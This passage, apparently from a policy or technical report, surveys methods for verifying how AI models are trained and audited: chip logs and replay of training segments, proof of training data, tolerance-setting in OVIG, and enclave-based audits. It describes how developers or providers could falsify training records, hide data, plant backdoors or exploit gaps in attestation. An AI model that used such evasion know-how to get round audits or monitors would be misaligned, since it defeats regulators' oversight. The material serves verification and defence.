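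No court has ruled on this argument. The closest case came in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI get into a gunman's iPhone and Apple objected that writing the necessary software would be compelled speech. The FBI got into the phone by other means before the courts ruled on that objection.

The third step looks the weakest. *Junger* concerned the academic exchange of ideas about encryption, whereas nobody reads a backdoor inside a data centre. Mark Bennett and Kyle Langvardt, two of the critics Lu cites, argue that purely functional code is not protected speech, and many courts distinguish functional from expressive code. Lu answers that a provider's encryption is both. But almost any software expresses some choice by its maker, so her reasoning could call into question many ordinary product design rules.

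The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act also counts against her argument. Since 1994 it has required American phone companies to build their networks so that officials with legal authority can tap calls, and courts have not struck it down as compelled speech. But Congress exempted the companies from decrypting calls when they do not hold the key. The act is therefore a precedent for requiring a company to build in access, but not to break its customers' encryption.

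Lu recommends that lawmakers limit reports to objective measurements, and that they use technology that confirms compliance without revealing the underlying data.

### Auditors by agreement

Most of these objections no longer apply if a company agrees to an inspection of its own files. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX did so in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments they signed with Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The companies must form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

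It is unclear whether the auditors may see code, training data or hyperparameters. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Unless those standards settle the question, each company will probably negotiate access in its contract with an auditor that it chooses and pays. The auditor could then check the company's statements about a training run only as far as the company allowed.

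Amazon and Microsoft, two of the three dominant cloud companies, are not among the six. Google is, but it can consent only for itself, so it could show an auditor the data behind its Gemini models but not the files of companies that rent its machines. If officials pressed Google to search those files as well, a court might find that it was acting as the government's agent.

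## Replaying parts of a training run: Shavit's proposal and proof of training data

An auditor can check a company's account of a training run by doing some of the training again. Developers save copies of a model's weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. If the account is true, running the declared code on the declared data with the declared hyperparameters should reproduce each checkpoint from the one before. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the auditor replays only a sample of it.

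Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system of inspections around this idea. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) He left open how to prove that a developer's record of a run is genuine. A few months later, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, offered a partial answer and tested it in experiments.

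### From a chip's log to a replay

Shavit wanted governments to be able to enforce rules on the training of large models, and countries to be able to check one another's compliance, without interfering with consumer devices. He starts with the chips because a developer can hide files but cannot train a large model without a great deal of specialised hardware. The inspection runs as follows:

1. From time to time, the chip's firmware (its built-in software) takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and logs a hash of it. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each hash covers only a piece of the model.
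2. The developer keeps a training transcript, which is a record of the run containing the code, the hyperparameters, the data in the order of use, and the checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and retrieves their logs.
4. For each logged hash, the developer names the run that it came from and produces the transcript. A hash that no transcript explains points to an undeclared run.
5. The verifier picks some segments of the run, each a stretch between two checkpoints, and replays them to see whether the transcript is genuine.
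6. If it is, the verifier compares the transcript with the rule, which might limit the number of operations or the kinds of data.

The logs reveal almost nothing because they contain only hashes, but they are only as reliable as the firmware. In a cloud, the provider controls the firmware, so a customer would find it hard to falsify the log. A provider that trains its own models has both a motive to falsify the log and access to the firmware, so the inspector has to rely on the chip's maker to ensure that the chip will not run altered firmware.

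### What the transcript gives away

In *ReplayAudit*, a system for checking fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) list what a checkpoint must contain before someone can resume training from it. Besides the weights, it needs the optimiser's running averages (which influence the size of each update), the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random-number generator and the place reached in the data. If any of these is missing, an honest replay can diverge from the original run.

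| Part of the transcript | Why a replay needs it | What a reader learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Code | It carries out each update | The model's architecture and the training method |
| Hyperparameters | They fix the size of batches and updates | The amount of computing, and the mixture of data if the developer sets it there |
| Data, in order | The same batches must come in the same sequence | The content itself, and how often the model saw it |
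| Checkpoints | They mark the start and end of each segment | The weights at every stage, including the finished model |

The transcript would therefore show whether a customer trained mainly on protein sequences. It is also among the most valuable things an AI company could hand over, because it explains how to make the next model, which a thief who took only the finished weights would still have to guess.

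Choi and colleagues say that their method requires the developer to disclose training data, weights and code. They assume the verifier can keep these secret, and leave the protection of secrets to later work.

Shavit proposes replaying the segments in a cluster that both sides trust, with no outside network connection. In principle, the developer could give the verifier only hashes of the data and weights, and bring the files to the cluster for the test. The verifier would learn whether the segments matched. A program that both sides had read beforehand could also count the protein sequences there and report only their share of the data.

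Such a cluster would avoid one fault of the locked room in San Francisco, where OpenAI ran the machines that the publishers' inspectors used. But somebody has to build it with hardware able to reproduce the original computation, and convince two distrustful parties that it won't leak data or report false results. Later designs hide the replay from the verifier inside trusted hardware, replace it with a mathematical proof, or adapt it to inspections between rival states.

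### How many segments to replay

Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false and the verifier replays *k* segments chosen at random. Each choice misses the false segments with probability 1 − *f*, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. If 1 per cent of segments are false, 300 replays give a chance of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent.

| Share of segments that are false | Replays needed for a 95 per cent chance |
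|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 29 |
| 1 per cent | 299 |
| 0.1 per cent | 2,995 |

The formula assumes that the run has many more segments than the verifier replays. For short runs, the verifier's exact odds are slightly better. Xia and colleagues calculate the odds for a run of 200 steps, of which the auditor checks ten. The chance of catching at least one false step is 5 per cent if one step is false, 23 per cent if five are, and 41 per cent if ten are.

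The same arithmetic applies to inspecting chips in step 3. If a company with 10,000 chips secretly trained on 100 of them, an inspector who read the logs of 300 chips would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one that took part. This assumes that every chip used in the secret run logged at least one hash during it. If only half did, the inspector would need to read the logs of about 600.

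The choice of segments also has to come after the developer has committed to the whole transcript, or the developer could make only those segments honest. In the full design of *ReplayAudit*, the auditor takes the random numbers from a public source that nobody can predict, once the developer has sealed the records. (The prototype generates them locally.)

The computing needed for 300 replays depends on the length of a segment. A 90-day run with a checkpoint every hour has 2,160 segments, so replaying 300 of them takes 14 per cent of the original computing. With a checkpoint every five minutes, 300 replays take little more than 1 per cent, but the developer must store 25,920 checkpoints. For a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, where each parameter has a weight and two running averages stored at four bytes apiece, one checkpoint takes 12 terabytes and the whole set takes 311 petabytes.

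Choi and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a way around this. The verifier picks a long segment, and the developer reruns it on its own machines, saving checkpoints much closer together. The verifier then picks one of the shorter segments between these checkpoints, and the process repeats until the segment is small enough to replay with little compute.

Falsehoods of less than 1 per cent can still do harm. A false segment permanently corrupts the model, but every later segment can be reported truthfully because it starts from the corrupted weights and follows the declared steps, so only the false segment would fail a replay.

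### Tying a model to one dataset

Replay grew out of proof of learning, a 2021 scheme meant to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The idea was that the owner could show a chain of checkpoints that a thief could not produce without doing as much work. Other researchers soon found ways to forge the chain. Some constructed data that would lead from one chosen checkpoint to another. Others exploited the fact that the verifier checks only a sample. Choi and colleagues note that a verifier who can run only a tiny fraction of the replays will probably miss a modest number of false checkpoints.

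A regulator faces a harder opponent than a court deciding who owns a model. A thief wants to save computing, whereas a developer hiding forbidden data has already paid for the real run and may be willing to spend a lot more on a convincing false one. Choi and colleagues set a stricter aim, which they call "proof of training data". The developer must convince the verifier that a particular dataset produced a particular model, and should fail if it reports a substantially different dataset.

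Their first tool makes it hard to find a second dataset that also leads to the finished model. Training begins from random weights and takes the data in random order, and both depend on a seed, a number that starts the random-number generator. Under the protocol the developer may not simply choose the seed:

1. The developer hashes every item in the dataset.
2. The developer joins these hashes, adds a 32-bit number of its own choice, and hashes the result. This is the seed.
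3. A public random-number generator turns the seed into the starting weights and the order of the data.
4. The developer holds back the last items in that order and never trains on them, so that they can serve as a comparison later.

The number in step 2 lets the developer make several attempts at training on the same dataset. Changing a single letter of the data changes the seed, which changes the starting weights and the order of the training items. To forge a matching dataset, a developer would have to design it before knowing that order or what the weights would be when each item was used.

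A verifier can recompute the seed from the item hashes alone. Choi and colleagues do not prove that forgery is impossible, and their argument about the starting weights relies on an assumption about neural networks that they leave for future work.

### Testing what the model remembers

The second tool is a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment. A model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar text it has never seen, and the advantage fades as training goes on. Each checkpoint therefore contains weak evidence of the data the model trained on immediately before it.

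The verifier measures this using the loss, which is higher the worse the model predicts a text. A passage's memorisation score is the average loss on the held-back text minus the loss on the passage. The verifier calculates how much this score changes between the checkpoints before and after a segment. The score should rise more for passages from that segment than for passages from elsewhere in the data.

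If the declared order were false, a passage would be equally likely to land above or below the typical jump. In a test of 100 passages, 65 or more would then land above only about once in 570 attempts, so if the verifier finds 65 above, the declared order is probably right. Combining the evidence from all the checkpoints makes the test much stronger.

A related calculation puts an upper limit on how much of the declared data the developer skipped. The verifier finds the range containing the lowest tenth of the jumps among held-back passages, which the model certainly never trained on. If the developer skipped half the segment and 1 per cent of the trained passages fall into that range, then 5.5 per cent of the declared passages will (half of 1 per cent plus half of 10 per cent). The verifier divides this by 10 per cent and concludes that the developer skipped at most 55 per cent.

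These checks take about 1.3 per cent of the computing used in the original training, before any replays. The verifier computes losses on four samples, each as large as 1 per cent of the data, and this takes about a third as much computing as training on the same text (4 × 1 per cent ÷ 3).

### What the experiments caught

For their main experiments, Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters, on 8.8 billion tokens of web text. The run took 18,000 steps, and they saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also examined three Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, because the non-profit EleutherAI had published the exact order of the models' training data. They then simulated four kinds of false report.

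| False report | What they simulated | Did the memory test show it? | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped data | Training on all but 5, 50 or 95 per cent of a segment | Yes, even at 5 per cent | A replay would confirm it |
| Extra data | In one of the 18 segments, 50 per cent more web text or 5 per cent of computer code | No | An unusually large change in the weights, then a failed replay |
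| Two runs joined together | A switch to another run after the ninth checkpoint | Yes, because memory of earlier data stopped abruptly | A jump in the weights |
| Invented checkpoints | Artificial steps between two real checkpoints | Yes, with 1 per cent of the data | None needed |

The second row matters most for regulation, since a company is more likely to hide forbidden data than to pretend it trained on more than it did. The memory test fails in this case because the verifier can't test for passages that nobody has shown it. Replay works, but only on the segments the verifier chooses. With 18 segments, two random replays have an 11 per cent chance of including a particular one. The verifier therefore first looks for segments where the weights moved unusually far, then replays those along with a few random ones.

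This approach is quite good at detecting large deceptions but poor at detecting small ones. If a customer drew 60 per cent of every batch from protein data and declared only English text, every segment would be misreported and a single replay should expose it. Choi and colleagues concede that the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few segments, as well as copyright violations and hidden backdoors, which need very little data. The news publishers suing OpenAI could not have relied on it to show that a few articles were missing from a declared dataset. Misreported hyperparameters, small direct changes to the weights and combinations of several deceptions might also go undetected.

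The trace of recent data was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but weaker near the end of training, and nobody had tested it on a model close to the size of the leading ones. The protocol also needs the data to exist before training starts, so it can't cover reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at tasks. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning, so the protocol would cover only the earlier stages of making many models.

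Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, also reject the memory test as sufficient evidence because a correct memory of the declared data does not rule out undeclared data. Their system instead records a fingerprint of the weights at every update and replays occasional updates on the developer's machines during training. It computes the fingerprint by multiplying each block of weights by a fixed set of numbers, chosen so that altering only a few weights almost always changes the fingerprint. An alteration that leaves the fingerprint unchanged has to affect many weights, which makes it easier to catch in a replay.

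In a model with 2 billion parameters, this slowed training by at most 19 per cent, and the verifier needed no large cluster. But in the fast version the verifier has to trust a scrambled program on the developer's computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot tamper with it. That assumption is reasonable for their purpose of making published research more credible, but much weaker for a company with a lot to hide.

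### Why honest replays differ

Even when nobody cheats, running the same program on different chips usually produces slightly different weights. Computers round each result to a fixed number of digits, so the order of additions can change the sum. With three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Chips add many numbers in parallel, and different chip models group them differently. Each update starts from the previous one's result, so the differences can build up.

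The verifier therefore starts each replay from the developer's reported checkpoint, which stops errors from accumulating over the whole run, and accepts small differences at the end. Choi and colleagues measure the gap between the replayed and reported weights and divide it by the average distance the two moved during the segment. If both moved about 10 units and ended 0.1 apart, the error is 1 per cent. The designers of proof of learning set the limit for a single step at about a hundredth of the usual difference between two models trained separately by the same recipe, according to *Arbitrating the integrity of stochastic gradient descent with proof-of-learning* (2021), a post on the machine-learning security blog cleverhans.

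The tolerance must be strict enough to catch cheating but loose enough that honest developers pass. *OVIG*, the 2026 scheme for outsourced training, has the most careful method of setting it. Its trust problem is the reverse of Shavit's, since a customer who sends a training job to a provider worries that the provider will skip work to save money or plant a backdoor in the model.

OVIG compares gradients, the lists of numbers that tell the training program how to change each weight. It sets the tolerance in this way:

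1. Someone trains honestly for a short stretch and replays it on several types of chip. The experiments used ten, nine from Nvidia and one from AMD.
2. For each number in the gradient, they record the largest difference between the original and any replay.
3. They sort these differences and note the values at fixed points of the ranking, such as the median and the 95th percentile.
4. They multiply the values by a safety margin of three.

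A replay passes only if its differences stay below the limit at each of those points. Checking the whole ranking helps catch a change concentrated in a few weights, which might not show up in a single overall distance.

In tests, OVIG detected every case in which the provider left out data, reused old results, computed with less precision than promised or altered the input. The researchers then tried a subtler attack, in which the provider nudged the model towards chosen wrong answers while staying within the checker's limits. The attack succeeded on none of its targets under OVIG and on 86 per cent under a simplified version of Choi and colleagues' memory test, the same rate as with no check.

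A limit on the overall distance between weights, the kind of measure proof of learning uses, withstood the attack when replays covered a single training step of the language model. But the attack succeeded on 31 per cent of targets when replays were 400 steps long, and on all of them at 2,000. Choi and colleagues judge replays of 1,000-step segments by a similar distance, so a regulator would want shorter segments or OVIG's finer comparison.

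### The risk to honest developers

Even OVIG's tolerance would cause problems in a large inspection, because replaying more segments raises the chance of a false rejection as well as the chance of catching a cheat. Before the safety margin was added, the tolerance wrongly rejected up to 0.43 per cent of honest steps. If the verifier replayed 300 segments with that error rate, and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 1 − 0.9957³⁰⁰, or 73 per cent.

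The margin reduces the problem but does not remove it. With the margin in place, a tolerance calibrated on one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1 per cent of honest intervals on another, although most other changes to the set-up led to wrongful rejection of no more than 0.1 per cent. To keep the risk of any wrongful rejection below 5 per cent over 300 replays, the error rate per replay has to be under 0.02 per cent, and testing that would take many thousands of honest replays. Repeating a failed segment, as Choi and colleagues propose, deals with random noise but does not help if the tolerance is wrong for the dataset.

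In OVIG the customer arranges the calibration and wants it strict. If a regulator is checking the customer, the customer will want it loose, so the regulator or a neutral laboratory ought to do it. A regulator also could not copy the rest of the scheme unchanged. OVIG checks whether the provider followed a recipe that the customer has published. A developer under investigation writes the recipe itself, possibly after the training run, which is why Choi and colleagues had to tie the seed to the data.

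OVIG does not keep data private during an audit. A committee of auditors sees the evidence, and the scheme assumes that most of them are honest. Replaying 5 per cent of a million-step run, in stretches of 2,000 steps, added 14.3 per cent to the computation, partly because several committee members repeat the same work. Saving a checkpoint every 2,000 steps instead of every step cut the stored evidence from 91 terabytes to 46 gigabytes, though the job trained only 25 million of the model's parameters.

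That level of checking covers 25 of 500 intervals. If the provider falsified five of the 500, it would escape detection more than three times in four. OVIG therefore makes the provider pay a deposit, which it loses if it is caught. For this job the necessary deposit was about $490, and checking only 1 per cent of intervals raised it to about $2,400. Regulators could make the same trade-off between checking and fines, but money may not deter a developer that badly wants a forbidden model.

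Removing the differences would make a tolerance unnecessary. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) does this by recording how the original machine rounded its results, so that a different machine can round the same way. OVIG estimates that this requires almost five times as much extra computing as its own method and over a thousand times as much storage.

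Xia and colleagues instead fixed the rules of arithmetic in advance and reproduced 2,100 fine-tuning steps bit for bit on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. With exact replay, any difference is suspicious. But they trained only small add-ons to those models, and keeping tens of thousands of chips synchronized for months is much harder.

They also tried choosing segments where the reported loss or the size of the update looked odd. In one set of tests, this method flagged 9 of 15 steps with a false learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps that the provider had skipped. When the method worked, it cut the audit time by 49 or 67 per cent, and when it did not, the audit took 38 per cent longer. The provider reports these figures, so a careful cheat could make them look normal.

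### Runs that nobody declares

A replay can test whether a transcript is accurate, but it cannot reveal a training run that has no transcript. Choi and colleagues compare their protocol to inspections of nuclear launchers under the New START treaty, in which one country examines what the other has declared. They contrast this with monitoring of uranium enrichment, which is meant to detect a new weapons programme as it develops.

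Shavit's chip logs are meant to reveal undisclosed training runs, because a secret run leaves hashes that the developer cannot explain. Without the logs, an inspector replaying training would need another way to check that the developer had disclosed every run, such as a provider's usage metadata. The logs also depend on the inspector knowing where the chips are. Someone with a large store of chips that were unregistered or lacked the logging firmware could train on them without inspectors ever sampling them, so Shavit also wants governments to monitor the supply chain and prevent anyone from building up such a store.

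## Audits inside trusted hardware: the Attestable Audits prototype

Shavit's neutral cluster would need a builder and an operator whom both the developer and the inspector trust. With a trusted execution environment, or enclave, both sides trust a chip instead. The enclave hides code and data from whoever runs the machine and gives outsiders signed evidence of which program it has loaded. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design, with a prototype, for using enclaves to test an AI model without the auditor seeing the model or the developer seeing the test questions.

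### How an enclave proves what it is running

The first enclaves protected single programs and had little memory. Newer ones from Intel, AMD and Amazon protect a whole virtual server, which makes room for AI work. They operate roughly as follows:

1. The processor encrypts data before writing it to the memory chips, with a key that no software can read. The hypervisor still manages the memory but sees only scrambled data, though it can tell which parts of memory the program uses and when.
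2. As the virtual server starts, the processor hashes each piece of software it loads. It joins each hash to the previous result and hashes the two together. The final value, called the measurement, therefore depends on everything loaded and on the order of loading.
3. The program inside creates a public key, which anyone can use to lock a file, and a private key, which opens such files and never leaves the enclave.
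4. The processor signs a report that contains the measurement and the public key. This report is the attestation.
5. The owner of a secret checks the attestation and only then encrypts the secret with the public key and sends it.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes the check in the last step. The signature must lead back to the chip's maker through a chain of certificates, and the measurement must match a program the checker has approved. The report must also contain a random number the checker has just chosen, so that nobody can reuse an old report.

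This lets several parties use their confidential files together without showing them to one another. Suppose an auditor has secret test questions, a developer has a model's weights, and a hospital has patient records for testing the model. Each party checks the same attestation and sends its files encrypted. The program inside the trusted hardware reads all three sets of files and releases only a score.

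A program that can read everything could also leak it, so the parties need to agree on the program beforehand. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, recommends letting every party read the source code. The parties must also be sure that the program in the enclave was built from that code. If the build process always produces an identical file from the same code, each party can compile the code and check that the result matches the program in the enclave.

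### The three steps

Attestable Audits has one optional step before the audit and one after it.

1. In the preparation step, the developer loads the full model into an enclave, which makes a compressed copy by storing each weight with fewer bits. The enclave signs the hashes of both versions and publishes them in a public log, so that others can accept the copy as a version of the original.
2. For the audit, a fresh enclave receives the encrypted model from the developer and the encrypted test code and questions from the auditor, who has agreed them with the regulator. It runs the tests in a sandbox, a closed-off area from which neither the tests nor the model can tamper with the rest of the enclave. It then publishes one overall score with a signed record of which model and which tests produced it.
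3. When the model goes into use, another enclave fetches those records and shuts down if the hash of the model it has loaded does not match them. Each answer to a user comes with a signed statement that links the model, the score, the question and the answer.

The last step fills a gap in ordinary audits, where a company can pass with one model and serve another. The European Commission's evaluators, for example, could use it to rule out such a swap. A user who receives a harmful answer can also show the signed statement to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

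The preparation step is more questionable because the developer may serve the full model based on an audit of the compressed copy, and compression can change a model's behaviour. The signed record shows only that the compressed copy was made from the full model.

### Results on Llama 3.1

Schnabl and colleagues ran the prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had no access to a GPU. They tested the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, with each weight compressed to 4 bits. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, XSum asks for summaries of news articles, and ToxicChat contains prompts that may provoke offensive answers.

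Attestable Audits compared the enclave with three ordinary set-ups. Two ran the same compressed model on processors without an enclave, and the third ran the uncompressed model on an Nvidia L40S GPU.

| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | GPU, uncompressed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per hour | $0.38 | $0.19 | $0.38 | $0.89 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
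| Cost of 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| Correct answers on MMLU | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Similarity to reference summaries (1 is best) | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave reduced speed by only a tenth on the same number of cores, but it doubled the cost, mainly because Amazon requires a larger machine, part of which serves the host. The lack of a GPU mattered far more. Schnabl and colleagues put the enclave's cost at 21.7 times that of a GPU, but their prices give that ratio for a CPU without an enclave ($2.61 ÷ $0.12) and about 48 for the enclave.

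Running 10,000 prompts with 256-token answers would take one such machine 16 days and cost about $150. The GPU would finish in three and a half hours for about $3. An auditor could divide the work among many enclaves, so the delay is manageable for a model of this size. Larger models would not fit in the enclave's memory.

The enclave did not measurably reduce accuracy. With 500 questions, chance typically moves a score near 50 per cent by about two points, which could explain the differences among the three set-ups that ran the compressed model. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the accuracy gap with the GPU to compression and a shorter context window, which limits how much text the model can process at once.

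The gap may also be smaller than the table suggests. Attestable Audits reports 57.4 per cent for the enclave after excluding replies the software could not read as answers, and gives a second figure of 54.6 per cent for the uncompressed model. If the 58.9 per cent also excludes unreadable replies, the like-for-like gap is between one and a half and three points.

The set-ups differed least on the toxicity test, where the enclave scored 2.4 per cent (12 of 500 answers) and the GPU 2.6 per cent (13 of 500). An audit for rare harmful behaviour would need many more prompts, and therefore faster hardware.

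### Faster hardware and the first pilots

Schnabl and colleagues expected a GPU enclave to cut the overhead to about five times. Nvidia's H100 already supported such enclaves, but only for one chip at a time. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, extends the protection to groups of chips by encrypting the links between them.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) compared the speed of jobs with confidential computing on and off, using a server with eight of these chips. With it on, serving a model with 229 billion parameters was about 1.5 per cent slower on four chips and 3 per cent slower on eight. Software that they had not adjusted for confidential computing lost 30 to 40 per cent of its performance. They work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in a low figure, but their explanation is plausible. They say the chips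 calculate at full speed, and encryption slows only the traffic between them and the commands from the main processor. They did not test whether the protection withstands attack.

Enclaves are now suitable for checks on any model that fits in one eight-chip server. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) described them as suitable mainly for checks on a single GPU, which is out of date for models of that size.

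OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for working with data without seeing it, piloted this approach with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes how the partners used an enclave on an H100 to test a model against a biology dataset that the institute hosted. Anthropic supplied an open-source model as a stand-in for its own, so no valuable weights were at risk.

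A later project did use a company's own model. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google's security, legal and engineering staff took part, and the prompts came from unpublished sets held by Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the benchmarking group MLCommons. The American standards agency NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides' secrets.

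Enclaves can also enforce rules while a model works. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built *KNOX*, a test environment for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software. They based its requirements on the EU AI Act, which obliges each member state to have a "regulatory sandbox" for trying out AI systems before sale. For each request, KNOX lists the actions the agent should need and the privacy laws that apply. A monitor inside the enclave checks every action against this list, blocks those that don't fit and records the decision.

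Regulators in several countries can check the same signed record without seeing the weights. Signing and recording added less than 1 per cent to the running time. So far Duddu and colleagues have used only public models.

### Auditing a training run, its data or its settings

An auditor can test a finished model whenever the developer agrees, but those tests reveal little about which files produced it. For an attestation of training, the developer must run the whole job in an enclave from the start or replay part of it there.

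In *PAL\*M*, Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) built a system for this on an Intel processor and one H100. The enclave hashes the model's design, the training data, the hyperparameters, the tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) and the finished model, then signs all the hashes together. A verifier who trusts the enclave learns, without seeing any of the files, that these inputs produced this model, so the developer's declaration is accurate in the sense used earlier.

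Large datasets complicate the hashing because they do not fit in the enclave's protected memory. The program fetches records from an ordinary disk in random order, and the operator could swap some after the enclave has hashed the dataset. PAL*M therefore hashes each record into a number as the training program reads it. It multiplies these numbers together and keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime, so the result does not depend on the order of the records.

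For example, if the prime is 11 and three records give the numbers 3, 5 and 7, their product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 11. The order in which the program reads the records doesn't change this result. If the operator replaces the third record with one that gives 8, the product is 120 and the remainder is 10. The real system uses a prime of 2,048 bits, which makes it impractical to find a substitute with the same remainder. It also attaches each record's position in the dataset to the record before hashing it, so the operator cannot deliver record 9 when the program requests record 4.

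| Task in PAL*M | Time without the hashing | Time with it |
|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on a collection of books, reading from disk | 401 minutes | 425 minutes |
| The same training with the whole dataset in protected memory | 402 minutes | 402 minutes |
| Calculating statistics about the dataset, reading from disk | 332 minutes | 577 minutes |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters), reading from disk | 258 minutes | 262 minutes |

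Hashing takes about 2.4 milliseconds per record whatever the task, so it takes up a small share of the running time in training but a large share in a quick count. Both columns are for jobs inside an Intel enclave, so they exclude the overhead of confidential computing itself. Asad and Grunseid measured that overhead at 10 to 13 per cent for training on eight Blackwell chips.

The hashes alone would not show whether a customer trained mainly on protein sequences. For this, Chantasantitam and colleagues provide another kind of attestation, in which an enclave calculates a statistic about a dataset and signs it together with the dataset's hash. If that hash matches the one in the training record, the statistic describes the data declared for the run. But it describes the files as stored, not the mixture that the run drew from them. A program that counted protein tokens as the training job read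 them would give the right answer. PAL*M could apparently support such a program, because adding a new measurement takes only a new script.

A hash hides a short file of hyperparameters poorly, because a verifier could hash each likely combination of batch size, learning rate and model size and look for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the file before hashing it.

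PAL*M covers only one server, and its designers leave proofs for training across many machines to future work. The largest models train on thousands of servers, so this is a serious limitation. Other attempts are narrower or less complete:

- *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a way to use ordinary GPUs. They do the heavy arithmetic, and an enclave on the main processor recomputes a random part of it to catch errors. The aim is to prove that training followed differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model can reveal about any one record. The unprotected GPUs presumably have to handle the data in readable form, so this method checks the training without hiding it from the machine's operator.
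- AICert, a tool from the company Mithril Security for recording how a model was trained, was still unfinished in August 2025, according to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*.

Even a complete attestation covers only the enclave that signed it, so the operator could run undeclared work on a second virtual server.

### A product designed to shut the provider out

Cloud companies sell enclaves mainly as protection for customers' data against the cloud companies themselves. In its *Confidential Computing Primer*, the AI company Cohere tells customers of one service that neither the hypervisor nor the cloud operator can read the service's memory. The same protection stops an inspector from reading that memory, even with the operator's help.

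The guide by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sets out what a confidential inference service should guarantee each party. The user's messages and the model's answers should be readable only by the user and inside the enclave. The model's owner should be able to run the weights on another company's machines without letting that company copy them. The cloud provider should be able to assure both the user and the model's owner that it cannot read the messages, the answers or the weights. Inside the enclave, the hardware disables debugging tools and performance counters because they could reveal the data.

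Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, which announces the guide, presents the technique as security for both its weights and its users' data. A service can choose to protect the weights in an enclave while the provider still decrypts users' messages on the way in, and the provider could then screen them for abuse. To keep the provider from reading or screening messages, the service must encrypt them all the way from the user's device to the enclave.

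Full confidentiality would have changed two of the earlier cases. Microsoft chose not to open the Israeli military's files, but it could not have read them if the military had kept its own keys and processed its recordings only in enclaves. OpenAI could preserve and hand over chats because it held them in readable form. The online essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* predicts that services that cannot read their users' queries will become the default, and notes that a subpoena cannot make a company produce data it cannot read.

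Oversight can be built into the program that runs inside the enclave. Gloria Z suggests sending every request through safety filters and access checks there, and keeping a tamper-evident log of how much computing each request used. Suspicious messages would go to a second private system that determines how to handle them. An auditor could confirm that these checks are in place, without reading anyone's messages, by requesting the same attestation that the user's software examines.

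Attestation has an advantage over a provider's promise because if a government or company secretly widened the monitoring, the measurement would change, and a user's software could refuse to connect. Lu recommended this kind of technology to American lawmakers.

But the designers must know what the audit should measure before the work starts. A program that reports the share of protein sequences in a training run will not report chemical data if a regulator becomes worried about that a year later. A rule requiring customers to keep their files for some years could reduce the problem. A new audit program could then examine the files in a new enclave, and the hashes in the original attestation would show whether they were the same files. If the customer had deleted the files, the hashes would be of little use.

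Some usage metadata would still be available, including billing records and power readings taken at the cable. More detailed readings are harder to get. Asad and Grunseid found that, by design, Nvidia's profiling tools are disabled in confidential mode and some timers become unreliable. Gloria Z would like to compare declared work with performance counters, but acknowledges that researchers have extracted secrets from enclaves by reading such counters.

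### Settings missing from the measurement

A measurement proves nothing about what it leaves out. Trail of Bits, a security firm, audited the design of WhatsApp's private AI service and, according to Gloria Z, found that incomplete measurement was a major source of weakness. Options set when starting a program can change its behaviour without changing its hash.

The Attestable Audits prototype shows how this could affect a score. It skips any prompt too long for the model's context window, which Schnabl and colleagues set at 4,096 tokens for two benchmarks and 8,192 for the third. A machine operator who could choose the window at launch could drop the longest questions, and the signed record would look the same. Putting such settings in the test code would prevent this, because the enclave hashes that code.

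The published pseudocode for the audit step contains a similar slip. According to the text, the attestation ties the score to the model and the tests, but the listing signs only the hashes of the model and the tests. If implemented literally, the pseudocode would let someone attach a different score to a genuine attestation. This is probably a drafting error and would be easy to correct, but reviewers need to look for omissions of this kind.

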